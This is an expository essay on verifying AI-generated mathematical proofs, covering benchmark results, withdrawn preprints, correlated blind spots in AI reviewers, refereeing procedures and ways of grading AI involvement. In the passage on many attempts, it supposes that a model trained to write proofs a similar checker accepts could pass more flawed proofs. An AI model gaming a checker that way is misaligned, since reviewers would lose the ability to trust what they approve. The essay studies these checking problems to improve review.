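ProofCouncil lost its tenth problem to server errors, and the Momus team reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run.

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed and 22 failed. For five of the failures, the system's output included a statement that the answer was partial. Of the 34 solutions without such a statement, half failed.

The referees flagged missing or faulty references in more than half of the solutions. A missing reference usually affects credit rather than correctness. For example, ProofCouncil and the UCLA system adapted Schwartz's published argument, down to the labels on the diagrams, without citing it, and both solutions passed. A wrong reference is more serious when the proof depends on it.

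Two systems can also make the same mistake. On a probability problem, the UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both relied on a pair of very similar lemmas and attributed them to sources that do not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas. Since both systems used the same underlying model, their agreement was weak evidence that the lemmas were true.

First Proof (2026) announced much better results for the third batch on 14 October. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, for $36. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists ProofCouncil as now combining models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a harness called MerLean solved four problems, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and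 Humanize, which used a model with publicly available weights, solved none. Siege declined to answer five problems, so it was right on three of the five it attempted. Humanize's solutions all contained major errors.

The improvement is real, but its size is hard to measure because both the problems and the scoring changed between the batches. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two batches into one success rate. References remained a weak point, with referees judging the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, though nearly all were correct.

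### Second thoughts about published proofs

OpenAI's February 2026 answers to the first batch show that a wrong proof can survive a company's own checks. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) recounts that OpenAI at first considered one of its attempts likely to be correct, then changed its assessment after criticism from experts and the wider community. OpenAI, which described the work as a "fast sprint", had used ChatGPT to help verify the answers, and for some problems people had picked the best of several attempts.

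OpenAI similarly corrected its October release, withdrawing three of the papers for errors less than 24 hours after posting them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers had Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at the frontier. On 12 November, Buzzard still counted three withdrawn papers.

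Three papers are 0.4 percent of the release, and all 17 corrections come to about 2.4 percent. These are minimum figures, because they count only the errors that somebody found, and the collection was far too large for experts to have read in the first few days. The low number of later withdrawals could mean that the remaining papers are sound or that few people have checked them.

An undetected error in one paper could also affect others that depend on it. For example, one paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. A serious error in either result would leave a gap in this proof, even if all 62 pages were right.

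Critics can be wrong as well. Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. None had a standing, confirmed finding of a serious error in a main result. One had originally reported such an error in a proof about quantum games, but the auditors withdrew the objection. The disputed condition involved the probability of W̄, the chance of losing a round (the bar means "not"). Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula gave the chance of winning instead. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but did not apply to the paper.

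Sienicki and Sienicki also classify the verification of one result, a proof about the volumes of convex bodies, as incomplete. Two assessments found no confirmed error in it, but one recommended major revisions because some passages were too compressed to check. The reports differ in depth, and three of the ten results had only one report each, so the absence of confirmed errors is encouraging but falls well short of a full check.

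### Whether models can find the errors

A model that could reliably find such mistakes would save referees a lot of work. Testing whether a model can do this requires proofs with known errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test from the second batch of First Proof. The test excludes one system whose solutions contained many errors, keeps only the solutions on which the referees agreed, and merges the referees' complaints into a list of errors for each solution. Models may search the web, except for the sites that hold the referee reports. The design is sensible, but leaving out the disputed solutions probably removes some of the hardest cases. The lists also include only the errors that the referees noticed, so a model gets no credit for finding one they missed.

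The results of such tests depend on what counts as a serious error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies two standards. For olympiad problems, a missing argument is a substantial error if it is needed and not routine. For First Proof problems, the same omission is minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it that nobody has shown to fail. The second standard is closer to how experts write for one another, but it could excuse some of the hurried treatment of hard steps that First Proof's referees complained about.

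Graders often get help that they would not have with a new theorem. One of the prompts in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives the model a correct reference solution to compare with the proof. Other checks cover only the conclusion, but a worthless proof can still reach the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. *Continual Graph Memory*, for example, used a second language model to compare its system's answers with First Proof's published ones, and states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

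When several models review a proof, the recorded verdicts can give a false impression of agreement. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which a Gemini model gave 3/5 as the answer to a problem and concluded that a known limit of 2/3 was not the best possible. Both claims were wrong. Two of the three reviewing models found real faults in the proof. The third never reviewed it because its service returned an error message, which the software recorded as a rejection, so the stored result looked unanimous. This recording mistake was harmless because the proof was wrong anyway.

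Even with a good checker, most accepted proofs can be wrong when a model makes many attempts at a problem it rarely solves. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on one try in a hundred, and a checker accepts every correct proof and one flawed proof in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts all 10 correct proofs and 99 of the 990 flawed ones, so about 91 percent of the accepted proofs are wrong. This assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to how the model writes. If the model was trained to write proofs that a similar checker accepts, the share of wrong proofs could be higher.

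Lean code may help identify the more reliable written proofs. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports on a competition with human graders, in which written proofs were more often correct when the accompanying Lean formalization was more complete. Formalizing a proof may expose errors in it, or the stronger entrants may have been better at both writing and formalizing proofs. For three of the questions, the first correct solution had no Lean formalization.

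### How small error rates add up

A long proof can fail even if its author rarely makes a mistake. If a proof has 200 steps, and each is right with probability 0.999 independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. If the probability per step is 0.99, the chance falls to about 0.13. For a 0.95 chance that all 200 steps are right, the error rate can be at most about 1 in 3,900 steps.

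Real errors are not independent, and data from student work show how much this can matter. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks proofs in ordinary language, reports that experts marked 137 student proofs with a total of 1,159 steps and found 117 wrong steps, or about one in ten. If errors were independent, a proof of average length, between eight and nine steps, would have about a 41 percent chance of containing none. In fact, 80 proofs, or 58 percent, had no wrong step, though 24 of those were incomplete. The mistakes clustered in the weaker proofs. Assuming independence therefore underestimated the share of proofs without a wrong step, and it may do the same for AI-written proofs.

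A theorem can be true even if its proof contains a wrong step, as with Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. The same arithmetic applies to papers that build on one another. If a theorem depends on three papers and each has a 0.95 probability of being sound, the probability that all three are sound is about 0.86, again assuming independence.

### The missing baseline

These error rates are hard to compare with those of mathematicians because there seems to be no good measurement of how often published proofs are wrong. The available figures come from special cases. Schmidt made roughly one correction for every 11 pages he checked of the four-colour proof, but that proof was unusually long and intricate. An expert refereed each human solution in First Proof's second batch before the test, and the contributors had to revise some of them.

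The figures for AI have a different gap, because companies and authors seldom publish their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Leech and colleagues give a rough denominator for the October release, reporting that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published papers on 372. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the attempts, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the other attempts produced convincing but wrong proofs, or how OpenAI recognized them.

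Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance and gave them to five AIs, with a budget of $300 for each problem. They accepted only answers proved in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four AIs solved none. These results measure how often a system succeeds on very hard problems, but they give no information about hidden errors in written proofs, because a flawed argument could not count as a solution.

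First Proof measures errors in written proofs, but it uses short problems that people had already solved, and it counts everything a system submitted. Authors who publish an AI-written proof have usually selected and checked it first, so their error rate could be much lower. Acuaviva and Acuaviva report that many of the solutions in Banach space theory that their model presented as complete passed their checks, and that they fixed minor mistakes where necessary. But "many" doesn't give an error rate, and the rate could be much higher for harder problems or less careful authors.

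Experts could estimate the error rate directly by refereeing a random sample of the October papers without Lean code, using First Proof's method. The sample would have to be large, because even if they found no serious errors in 40 papers, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 7 percent. First Proof needed 30 experts to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, and some of the October papers are many times longer.

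## What referees can do when they cannot check every step

Some AI-assisted papers run to hundreds of pages, far more than a few volunteer referees can check line by line, so referees have to choose which parts to check closely. Besides looking for mistakes, they have to look for ideas worth keeping, since even a flawed proof may contain one.

### A procedure for a long proof

A referee with limited time can work through a proof in this order:

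1. State the idea in one paragraph.
2. List the lemmas that carry the argument.
3. Test those lemmas on small or extreme cases.
4. Rederive the critical ones without looking at the text.
5. Check the hypotheses of every theorem that the proof imports.
6. Ask for formal proofs of the parts most likely to fail.
7. Record what you did not check.

Suppose a referee receives a proof, written by a model, of the classical theorem that every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares, such as 13 = 4 + 9. The theorem is true, but the proof contains two mistakes.

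The idea behind the proof that every prime p of the form 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares fits in a paragraph. There is a whole number x for which x² + 1 is a multiple of p. We can use x to find positive whole numbers a and b, both smaller than √p, for which a² + b² is also a multiple of p. Since a² + b² is less than 2p, it must equal p. A referee who cannot write a paragraph like this after a first reading should ask the author for one before going further.

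Two lemmas carry the argument, and the rest is algebra:

- The root lemma: for every odd prime p, some x makes x² + 1 a multiple of p.
- The counting lemma: for such an x, there are whole numbers a and b, not both zero and both smaller than √p in size, for which a − xb is a multiple of p.

The root lemma fails for p = 3. It is enough to test x = 0, 1 and 2, which give 1, 2 and 5, none of which is a multiple of 3. The lemma also fails for 7 and 11. It works for 5, 13 and 17, with x = 2, 5 and 4, and these are the primes the theorem is about. The referee now knows that the lemma is false as written and has a good guess at how to fix it.

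The model's proof of the counting lemma uses all pairs (u, v) of whole numbers from 1 to m, where m is √p rounded down. It relies on there being more pairs than possible remainders on division by p, so that two pairs must give the same remainder for u − xv, and subtracting one pair from the other gives a and b. A referee who puts the paper away and does the count for p = 13 gets 9 pairs and 13 remainders, which is too few pairs. Someone who only rereads the text can easily accept "more pairs than remainders" without counting. Starting from 0 instead of 1 repairs the proof, because it gives (m + 1)² pairs, which is always more than p (16 pairs when p = 13).

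The root lemma cites Wilson's theorem, which says that if p is prime, then 1 × 2 × … × (p − 1) is one less than a multiple of p. The citation is fine because p is prime here. Primality matters, since 21 also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 but is not a sum of two squares. The mistake is in the next step. Let h = (p − 1)/2. Pairing each number j up to h with p − j turns the product into (−1)ʰ(h!)², up to a multiple of p, but the model dropped the factor (−1)ʰ. That factor is 1 for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and −1 for all other odd primes, which explains why the lemma failed at 3, 7 and 11. If the lemma is restricted to primes that leave remainder 1, x = h! works.

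A referee can ask for a formal proof of just one intricate part of an argument, such as a counting lemma. In *Discussion* (Buzzard and others, 2025), a thread on Lean's chat forum, Tao suggested that authors could formalize such a part, take the lemmas it needs as axioms, and justify those lemmas in the usual way. Emily Riehl thought this would move some of the burden from readers back to authors. Others warned that learning Lean was a lot to ask, and that authors might hide their use of AI to escape the requirement. Autoformalization has since reduced the concern about learning Lean.

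When a proof is only partly formalized, referees have particular reason to check its axioms. If the author formalized everything except the root lemma and took the model's version of it as an axiom, Lean would accept a proof that 3 is a sum of two squares.

The record of what remains unchecked can be short:

> The main idea is sound. Lemma 1 is false for p = 3 but true for the primes the theorem needs. I rederived Lemma 2 and corrected the count. I tested the final step for p = 5, 13 and 17 but did not check the algebra in general. I did not check whether the argument is new.

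An editor learns more from this than from "the proof appears to be correct", and a second referee can start where the first one stopped. It also helps to separate mathematical mistakes from inadequate citations. First Proof's referees had to make that distinction when they asked for revisions, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

### Repairing the Banach space proofs

The five Banach space proofs of July 2026 show how much repair a good AI-written argument can need. Acuaviva and Acuaviva judged the model's proofs of four of the results to be essentially correct, and most of the work went into presentation. But the model had also misattributed a theorem, cited results imprecisely, made a few small errors, and labelled some steps "immediate" that still needed verification.

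One of the four results suits an extreme-case test. It states that every infinite-dimensional complex normed space contains infinitely many vectors of length 1 that are all at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε above 0, even after one vector in a pair is multiplied by any complex number θ of size 1. A referee can naturally test this in the space of sequences that tend to zero, where the length of a sequence is the size of its largest entry. The obvious candidates, sequences with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, are exactly 1 apart, so a proof that relied on them would be wrong. The sequences (1, …, 1, −1, 0, 0, …), which start with at least one 1 and have the −1 in different places, are far enough apart. The difference between two of them, after the multiplication, has entries 1 − θ and −1 − θ, at least one of which always has size √2 or more, so the theorem holds in this space.

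The model found two different proofs of this theorem. The second adds some confidence in the theorem, but less than a proof by an independent author would, because the two proofs share some techniques and come from the same model.

The fifth result needed much more work. It concerns whether a space called Lₚ(L₁) is primary, meaning that whenever someone splits it into two complementary parts, at least one part has the same structure as the whole. The printed proof takes up about 50 pages. Acuaviva and Acuaviva write that the raw output had the right architecture and most of the technical details but was not a complete proof. It only indicated some of the arguments and used terms before defining them. They reorganized it and made the indicated arguments precise.

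A referee who read that raw output only for gaps would have had good reason to reject it, and might have thrown away a workable plan for an open problem. Stating the idea first guards against this, but the authors should still do the repairs. Acuaviva and Acuaviva argue that referees should not have to clean up unclear AI-generated arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found themselves. They want authors to separate standard ingredients from new ones, give precise references and say where people checked the work.

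### Why random spot checks miss errors

A referee without time for a whole proof might be tempted to check a random sample of steps. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, two of them wrong, and the referee checks 40 chosen at random. The chance that both wrong steps are among the 160 unread ones is

(160/200) × (159/199) ≈ 0.64.

So the referee misses both errors about 64 percent of the time, even if they notice every wrong step they read. A referee who notices only 70 percent of the wrong steps they read would miss both errors about 74 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one error, a referee who notices every wrong step they read would have to check 137 of the 200 steps.

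Random sampling is a poor way to check a single proof, because one missed error can be enough to invalidate the proof. It works well for estimating how common errors are in a large collection, where a few missed ones hardly matter.

If a referee can choose 40 steps well enough to have an 80 percent chance of including any given error, the chance of missing both errors falls to about 4 percent, assuming the two are unrelated. The 80 percent is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured how well referees choose. But the errors that First Proof's referees found were often in the crucial step or in a citation that supported it, and the seven-step procedure covers both.

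### What a pass from an AI reviewer is worth

An AI reviewer can read all 200 steps, but how much its approval adds depends on how often it is wrong and what share of submitted proofs are sound. Suppose 70 percent are sound, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the flawed proofs but wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 such proofs.

| Stage | Sound | Flawed | Share that is sound |
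|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Passed by one checker | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| Passed by a second, independent checker as well | 567 | 12 | 98% |
| Passed by a second checker that errs on exactly the same proofs | 630 | 60 | 91% |

The independent checker removes four-fifths of the remaining flawed proofs, while a checker that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first removes none, so its approval adds no evidence. A report that "two AI reviewers found no errors" would look the same in both cases.

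Of the 310 proofs the first checker flags, 70 are correct, so an editor who rejected every flagged proof would turn away a tenth of the 700 correct ones. With two independent checkers, rejecting every proof that either one flagged would turn away 133 correct proofs. A person should therefore check the particular line an AI reviewer flags, and the decision should depend on what that person finds.

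### How independent AI reviewers really are

A recent case suggests that real checkers are far from independent. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with two Claude models and OpenAI's Codex missed an error in an early draft. If each round had independently had an 80 percent chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it about four times in a billion. A system called OSVerify found it, using an older model than some of those that had missed it, and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

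In OSVerify, one agent splits a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and proposes possible errors in each. Another agent then judges the proposed errors one at a time, deciding whether each is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* uses this design because judging one named error is easier than judging a whole proof. A small model's ability to tell good proofs from bad rose from 0.68 to 0.90 when it judged named errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Having the same model vote repeatedly on the whole proof helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

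OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. These results are impressive, but Liu is one of OSVerify's developers and helped write the Manin proof. The case studies also do not show how many false alarms people had to sort through.

A larger test better shows how often models miss the same issues. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes MathErrataBench, a set of 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues. Most of the issues come from corrections that authors made in later versions. GPT-6 Astra found 77 percent of the issues, the most of any model, and the ten other models found between 22 and 54 percent. All 11 models missed the same 72 issues.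 If their misses had been independent, the expected number of issues missed by every model would be less than one, calculated by multiplying their miss rates together.

The models did best on serious issues. GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47, and only one of the 72 issues that every model missed was serious. But GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in only 46 percent of the papers, and described them all correctly in 12 percent. The average model found 35 percent of the claims in the surrounding text that overstated the mathematics, compared with half of the issues in formal results.

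The test does not penalize false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the answer key has fewer than four. Some of the extra reports may be real errors that the authors never corrected, and others may be wrong, but a referee would have to check each one.

AI reviewers may find omissions especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst 30. All the reviewers together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A proof that skips its hardest step has the same kind of fault, though results from psychology papers may not carry over to mathematics.

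Checkers that use different methods should be less likely to miss the same errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built a reviewer that retrieves cited papers, checks mathematics with computer algebra and runs code to test numerical claims. They compared 12 reviewers on 357 planted errors and, unlike Litvak, also measured false alarms on clean copies. Their reviewer was better at checking citations in astrophysics papers but not in machine learning papers, where the other models appeared to recall the literature better. For a referee who already has one language model's review, a computer algebra check or a Lean proof of the key lemma is probably more useful than another model's review.

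### A 940-page draft and its readers

AI can also help readers check proofs written without it. On 20 November 2026, the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, also at Stanford. The draft, written without AI, proposed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned, and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had already spent months on it by then. Within about eight hours, readers had written to Vakil about problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models".

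No referee could read 940 pages in eight hours, so this is strong evidence of the models' speed. It is weaker evidence that they were better than the expert. Conrad may already have known about some of the problems, since Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post relaying Scientific American's reporting, quotes Conrad describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision". Neither account explains what the problems were or whether anyone could repair them.

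Alpöge's Lean proof had settled the truth of the hypothesis by the next day, so the value of Masullo's draft now lies in its argument. Seventeen million lines of Lean are hard to learn from, so a human-written proof with a sound idea would still be welcome after repairs. Besides listing the draft's errors, someone therefore has to work out whether its main idea survives them.

### The audit of "Ten Advances"

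In their audit of OpenAI's ten August results, Sienicki and Sienicki examine what readers can conclude when many people have each checked part of the work. They read 18 assessments, each of one chapter of OpenAI's manuscript, and sorted the criticisms using four possible findings, without reconstructing the proofs.

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | Someone has shown that a statement or inference is wrong | None still standing against a main result |
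| Unresolved gap | A necessary step lacks enough justification for others to verify it | Possibly in the proof about volumes of convex bodies |
| Expository omission | A reader can recover the missing derivation without changing the claim | A calculation that one proof describes only as "direct" |
| Verification incomplete | The reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge either way | The proof about convex bodies |

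The distinctions are useful because "no errors found" can describe very different amounts of work. For example, one reviewer recalculated the central constant in a result related to sphere packing, ½ log₂(2π/e), or about 0.6044, and got the same answer as OpenAI. That is good evidence for the constant, but the reviewer acknowledged in the report that they had not rederived all the estimates behind it.

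One reviewer of the convex bodies proof asked for major revisions and the other for minor ones. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to average the two recommendations. A favourable report cannot cancel the critical reviewer's objection unless it fills in the steps that reviewer could not verify.

The withdrawn objection, which arose when software dropped the bar from W̄, shows that referees need to check their own criticisms too. The altered formula could have a counterexample, so the mistake came to light only when the formula was compared with the typeset manuscript, and rechecking the objection's mathematics would not have exposed it. AI reviewers that read PDFs face the same risk, and Liu advises people who use them to supply, where possible, the LaTeX source, which records every bar and index.

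Later research produced evidence that no referee could have had in August. How much that evidence counts depends on how closely the new theorem matches the old one.

| Later work | What it supports | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers that reuse the construction of a non-sofic group, one that no finite set of permutations can approximate well | The method works in other people's hands | The details of OpenAI's proof |
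| A separate counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and the algebras built from them | The conjecture is false | OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of counterexamples |
| A stronger theorem about the closest vector problem | OpenAI's theorem is true, if the definitions match | OpenAI's own proof |
| A paper on when equality holds in the inequality for convex bodies | Other mathematicians find the result useful | The inequality itself |

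The closest vector problem asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point in n dimensions. OpenAI's theorem is that even approximating the shortest distance within a factor of n^(1/400) is hard. Z. Song then proved the same for a factor of n^(1/8 − ε), for arbitrarily small ε > 0. In a million dimensions, n^(1/400) is about 1.035 and n^(1/8) is about 5.6. A method that always came within 3.5 percent of the shortest distance would also come within a factor of 5, so if the looser task is hard, the stricter one must be too. Song's theorem therefore implies OpenAI's, even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake.

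Some of the later work also used AI. For instance, the separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture is independent of OpenAI's project, but it was developed with help from one of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The audit has limits that Sienicki and Sienicki mostly acknowledge. They organized the project that produced the assessments and took part in the assessment whose objection they later withdrew, so they were partly judging their own work. They used AI to help organize, write and check the article. The 18 assessments did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers, and the archive does not always show how much AI contributed to a report. The audit is best read as a guide to where further checking would help most, starting with the convex bodies proof.

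### More papers than referees can read

All of this takes time, and the number of papers is growing. According to *K2-Horizon*, arXiv received 284,486 new submissions in 2025, 53 percent more than in 2022, and the first nine months of 2026 brought 30 percent more than the same period in 2025. These figures cover every field, not just mathematics, and do not show how much of the growth came from AI. Tao points out that journals, prizes and hiring developed under "proof scarcity" and may work poorly under "proof abundance".

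Triage can save referees some time. Tao suggests that journals could automatically flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, much as they already screen for plagiarism, but he does not think such filters can replace human referees.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* gives a formula for what a filter saves. Let p be the share of submissions that are valid, c the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects, and f the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. For each valid proof that gets through, people have to review an average of

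1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))

submissions. Suppose one submission in ten is valid. Without a filter, referees read ten papers for each valid one. In a test on First Proof problems, with at most 5 percent of valid solutions rejected, repeated voting by a small model caught 36 percent of the invalid ones, and OSVerify with the same model caught 58 percent. At those rates, referees would read about 7.1 papers per valid one with voting and 5.0 with OSVerify. The developers deliberately used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so stronger ones may save more.

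That is a worthwhile saving, but the filter would still reject up to one valid proof in 20. A journal should therefore send the author the specific objection and allow a reply. The author can often answer a mistaken objection in a few lines, and will know what to repair if the objection is correct.

Authors can also run the checks before submitting. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a system that authors tried at STOC and ICML, two major computer science conferences. It found 34 percent more of the mathematical errors in a standard test than a single call to the model did. Early checks spare referees the obvious mistakes, but they also make the same tool less useful to the journal, since a paper revised until the tool finds nothing will nearly always pass when the journal runs the tool again. The journal would do better to use a different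 kind of checker and ask authors which ones they have already tried.

### Keeping manuscripts confidential

Referees may not be allowed to ask an AI tool to review a proof. The London Mathematical Society and SIAM forbid uploading manuscripts to AI tools, because an unpublished proof belongs to its author and an outside company might store it or train on it. This matters especially to mathematicians now that AI companies compete with them to prove theorems.

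*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) argues that such bans are hard to enforce and already out of date. Its author had received reports from referees who seemed not to have read the proofs, and tentatively concludes that a competent person using a frontier model would probably check the logic of economic theory better than a typical referee. This is a low standard, since the comparison is with referees who skip the proofs, and the evidence is one economist's experience. Still, the paper identifies a weakness in the bans, which protect the manuscript but don't ensure that anyone reads it.

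Running a model on a university's own computers avoids sending the manuscript to a company, and the loss in quality may be small for serious issues. On MathErrataBench, GLM-5.3, the best model with downloadable weights, found 52 percent of all issues, compared with 77 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but it found 42 of the 47 serious ones, only three fewer than Astra. GLM-5.3 needs a large server, which a journal or department would have to provide. Referees should still ask the editor first, because a rule against AI tools may cover local ones too.

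If the paper is already on arXiv, its text is public, but the referee's report is still confidential. When a journal allows reviewers to use AI, the Leiden Declaration asks them to be open about how they used it and to take responsibility for any significant recommendation. A referee should therefore check an AI reviewer's objection against the manuscript before passing it on, and be willing to defend it if the author replies.

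## How much AI involvement is acceptable

Mathematicians agree that a referee should send back a wrong proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it, but they disagree about correct proofs that came mostly from a machine. Some would treat them like any other proof. Others first want a person who understands the argument, a formal proof, or an explanation that people can learn from.

### Grading the AI's part

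*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, that gives each mathematical result a letter for the AI's share of the work. The paper also presents Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which one agent writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it.

| Level | Meaning | Example from the paper |
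|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People supply the core. AI searches the literature, does basic calculations or writes proofs the authors could have supplied | A paper on arithmetic volumes, whose authors replaced some of their own proofs with an AI's because they preferred it |
| C, collaboration | People and AI both contribute something essential | A paper on independence polynomials, for which Aletheia outlined the main proof and the authors worked out the details |
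| A, essentially autonomous | AI produces the core without essential human help | A paper calculating constants called eigenweights, for which people posed the questions and wrote up the answers |

A number from 0 to 4 then rates the result's mathematical significance. Level 0 would suit an olympiad or a student exercise, level 2 is publishable, level 3 belongs in one of the five leading journals, and level 4 is a landmark like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In early 2026, the paper's highest-rated autonomous result was the eigenweights calculation, at A2.

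The scale is generous to people in counting a result as H when a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own. This applies even if the research would not have happened without the conversation. The London Mathematical Society would still want the author to declare the conversation.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) instead grades AI involvement by how often people step in. At its highest level, "AI as Research Associate", an agent runs one experiment after another under a written plan, and the researcher occasionally reads its reports and adjusts the priorities. A project at that level could still count as a collaboration on the DeepMind scale if the main ideas came from the researcher.

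Feng and colleagues also propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of who asked for what and what came back. The card for the independence polynomials paper is much more informative than the letter C. It starts with a person asking for an inequality, which Gemini 3 Deep Think proved correctly. The person then asked for a harder extension, and Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas. The authors worked out the details and found simpler proofs. A link leads to the raw prompts and outputs.

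A card works best for a short exchange, and it can make the AI look more reliable than it is. The eigenweights card shows three questions, all answered fully correctly. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that success was rare, and that the paper grew out of a wider test in which Aletheia made no progress on most problems. They also note that mathematicians now have a reason to exaggerate the AI's role, because AI involvement brings publicity. Authors who fear losing credit are tempted to understate it, so raw records are useful in both cases.

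These grades don't measure whether anyone understands the result. Alpöge guided Claude for months towards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof would probably count as C4. The AI worked more autonomously on the eigenweights paper, yet a mathematician could write up the result and answer for it, which nobody can yet do for the whole Riemann proof. A rule that limited the AI's share of the work would therefore favour the Riemann proof, even though people understand it less.

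### Only correctness counts

The mathematician Timothy Chow expressed this view in a discussion that Buzzard started on Lean's chat forum in November 2025. He asked why an argument's origin should matter if people have properly vetted it, since nobody rejects a theorem because its author had the idea in a dream.

Formal proofs are the best example in support of this view. Two days after the release of the Riemann proof, the astrophysicist Angela Collier posted a mock announcement by someone whose "AI" had solved the problem in 250,000 pages that neither the author nor the reader could check. The blogger sunshowers (2026) replied in *When science communicators spread misinformation* that the joke depends on a false premise, because readers can check the proof with a computer. Mathematicians used to learn that a statement was valid by understanding why, but formal systems exist so that someone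 who trusts the logic and the software can accept a theorem without understanding its proof.

A correct proof can still fail to answer the question. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 open Erdős problems, and people graded 200 of the candidate solutions. Feng and colleagues report that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question as Erdős evidently meant it. The other 50 relied on an easier reading of the problem, which a person had to notice because a proof assistant's kernel could not.

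A correct answer may also be worth little by itself. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) recounts Tao's thought experiment about an AI-designed cancer treatment that has a formal certificate and has passed a large clinical trial, although no human understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a dying patient would take it anyway. They are right, but many theorems don't have that kind of practical value. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that the problem has little direct physical importance. Forecasters already know what their simulations can and cannot do, and an answer either way would not radically change how they model the weather. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while working on it.

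The Riemann hypothesis is a better example for those who care only about correctness, since many theorems begin "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true". But DeMillo and Lipton (2026), who wrote the 1979 paper on proof as a social process with Alan Perlis, argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that nobody goes through the literature systematically deleting the ifs. They write that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified.

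A yes-or-no answer can be useful even on its own, as a test for prime numbers shows. For a number n that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, the test raises a smaller number a, called the base, to the power (n − 1)/2 and divides the result by n. The number n passes if the remainder is 1 or n − 1. A prime passes for every base. A composite number fails for at least three-quarters of them, but it could still pass for every base someone happens to choose. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, a composite n must fail for some base no larger than 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 91 that limit is about 40.7, so testing bases up to 40 is enough. Base 2 already shows that 91 is composite, because 2⁴⁵ leaves remainder 57 when divided by 91, and indeed 91 = 7 × 13.

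Before November 2026, passing for all the bases up to that limit proved that a number was prime only if one assumed the hypothesis. Passing now proves it without any assumption, even though nobody can explain why the hypothesis holds. The practical gain is small, because since 2002 mathematicians have had a slower test that needs no assumption. But the example shows that DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they call an unreadable proof effectively useless.

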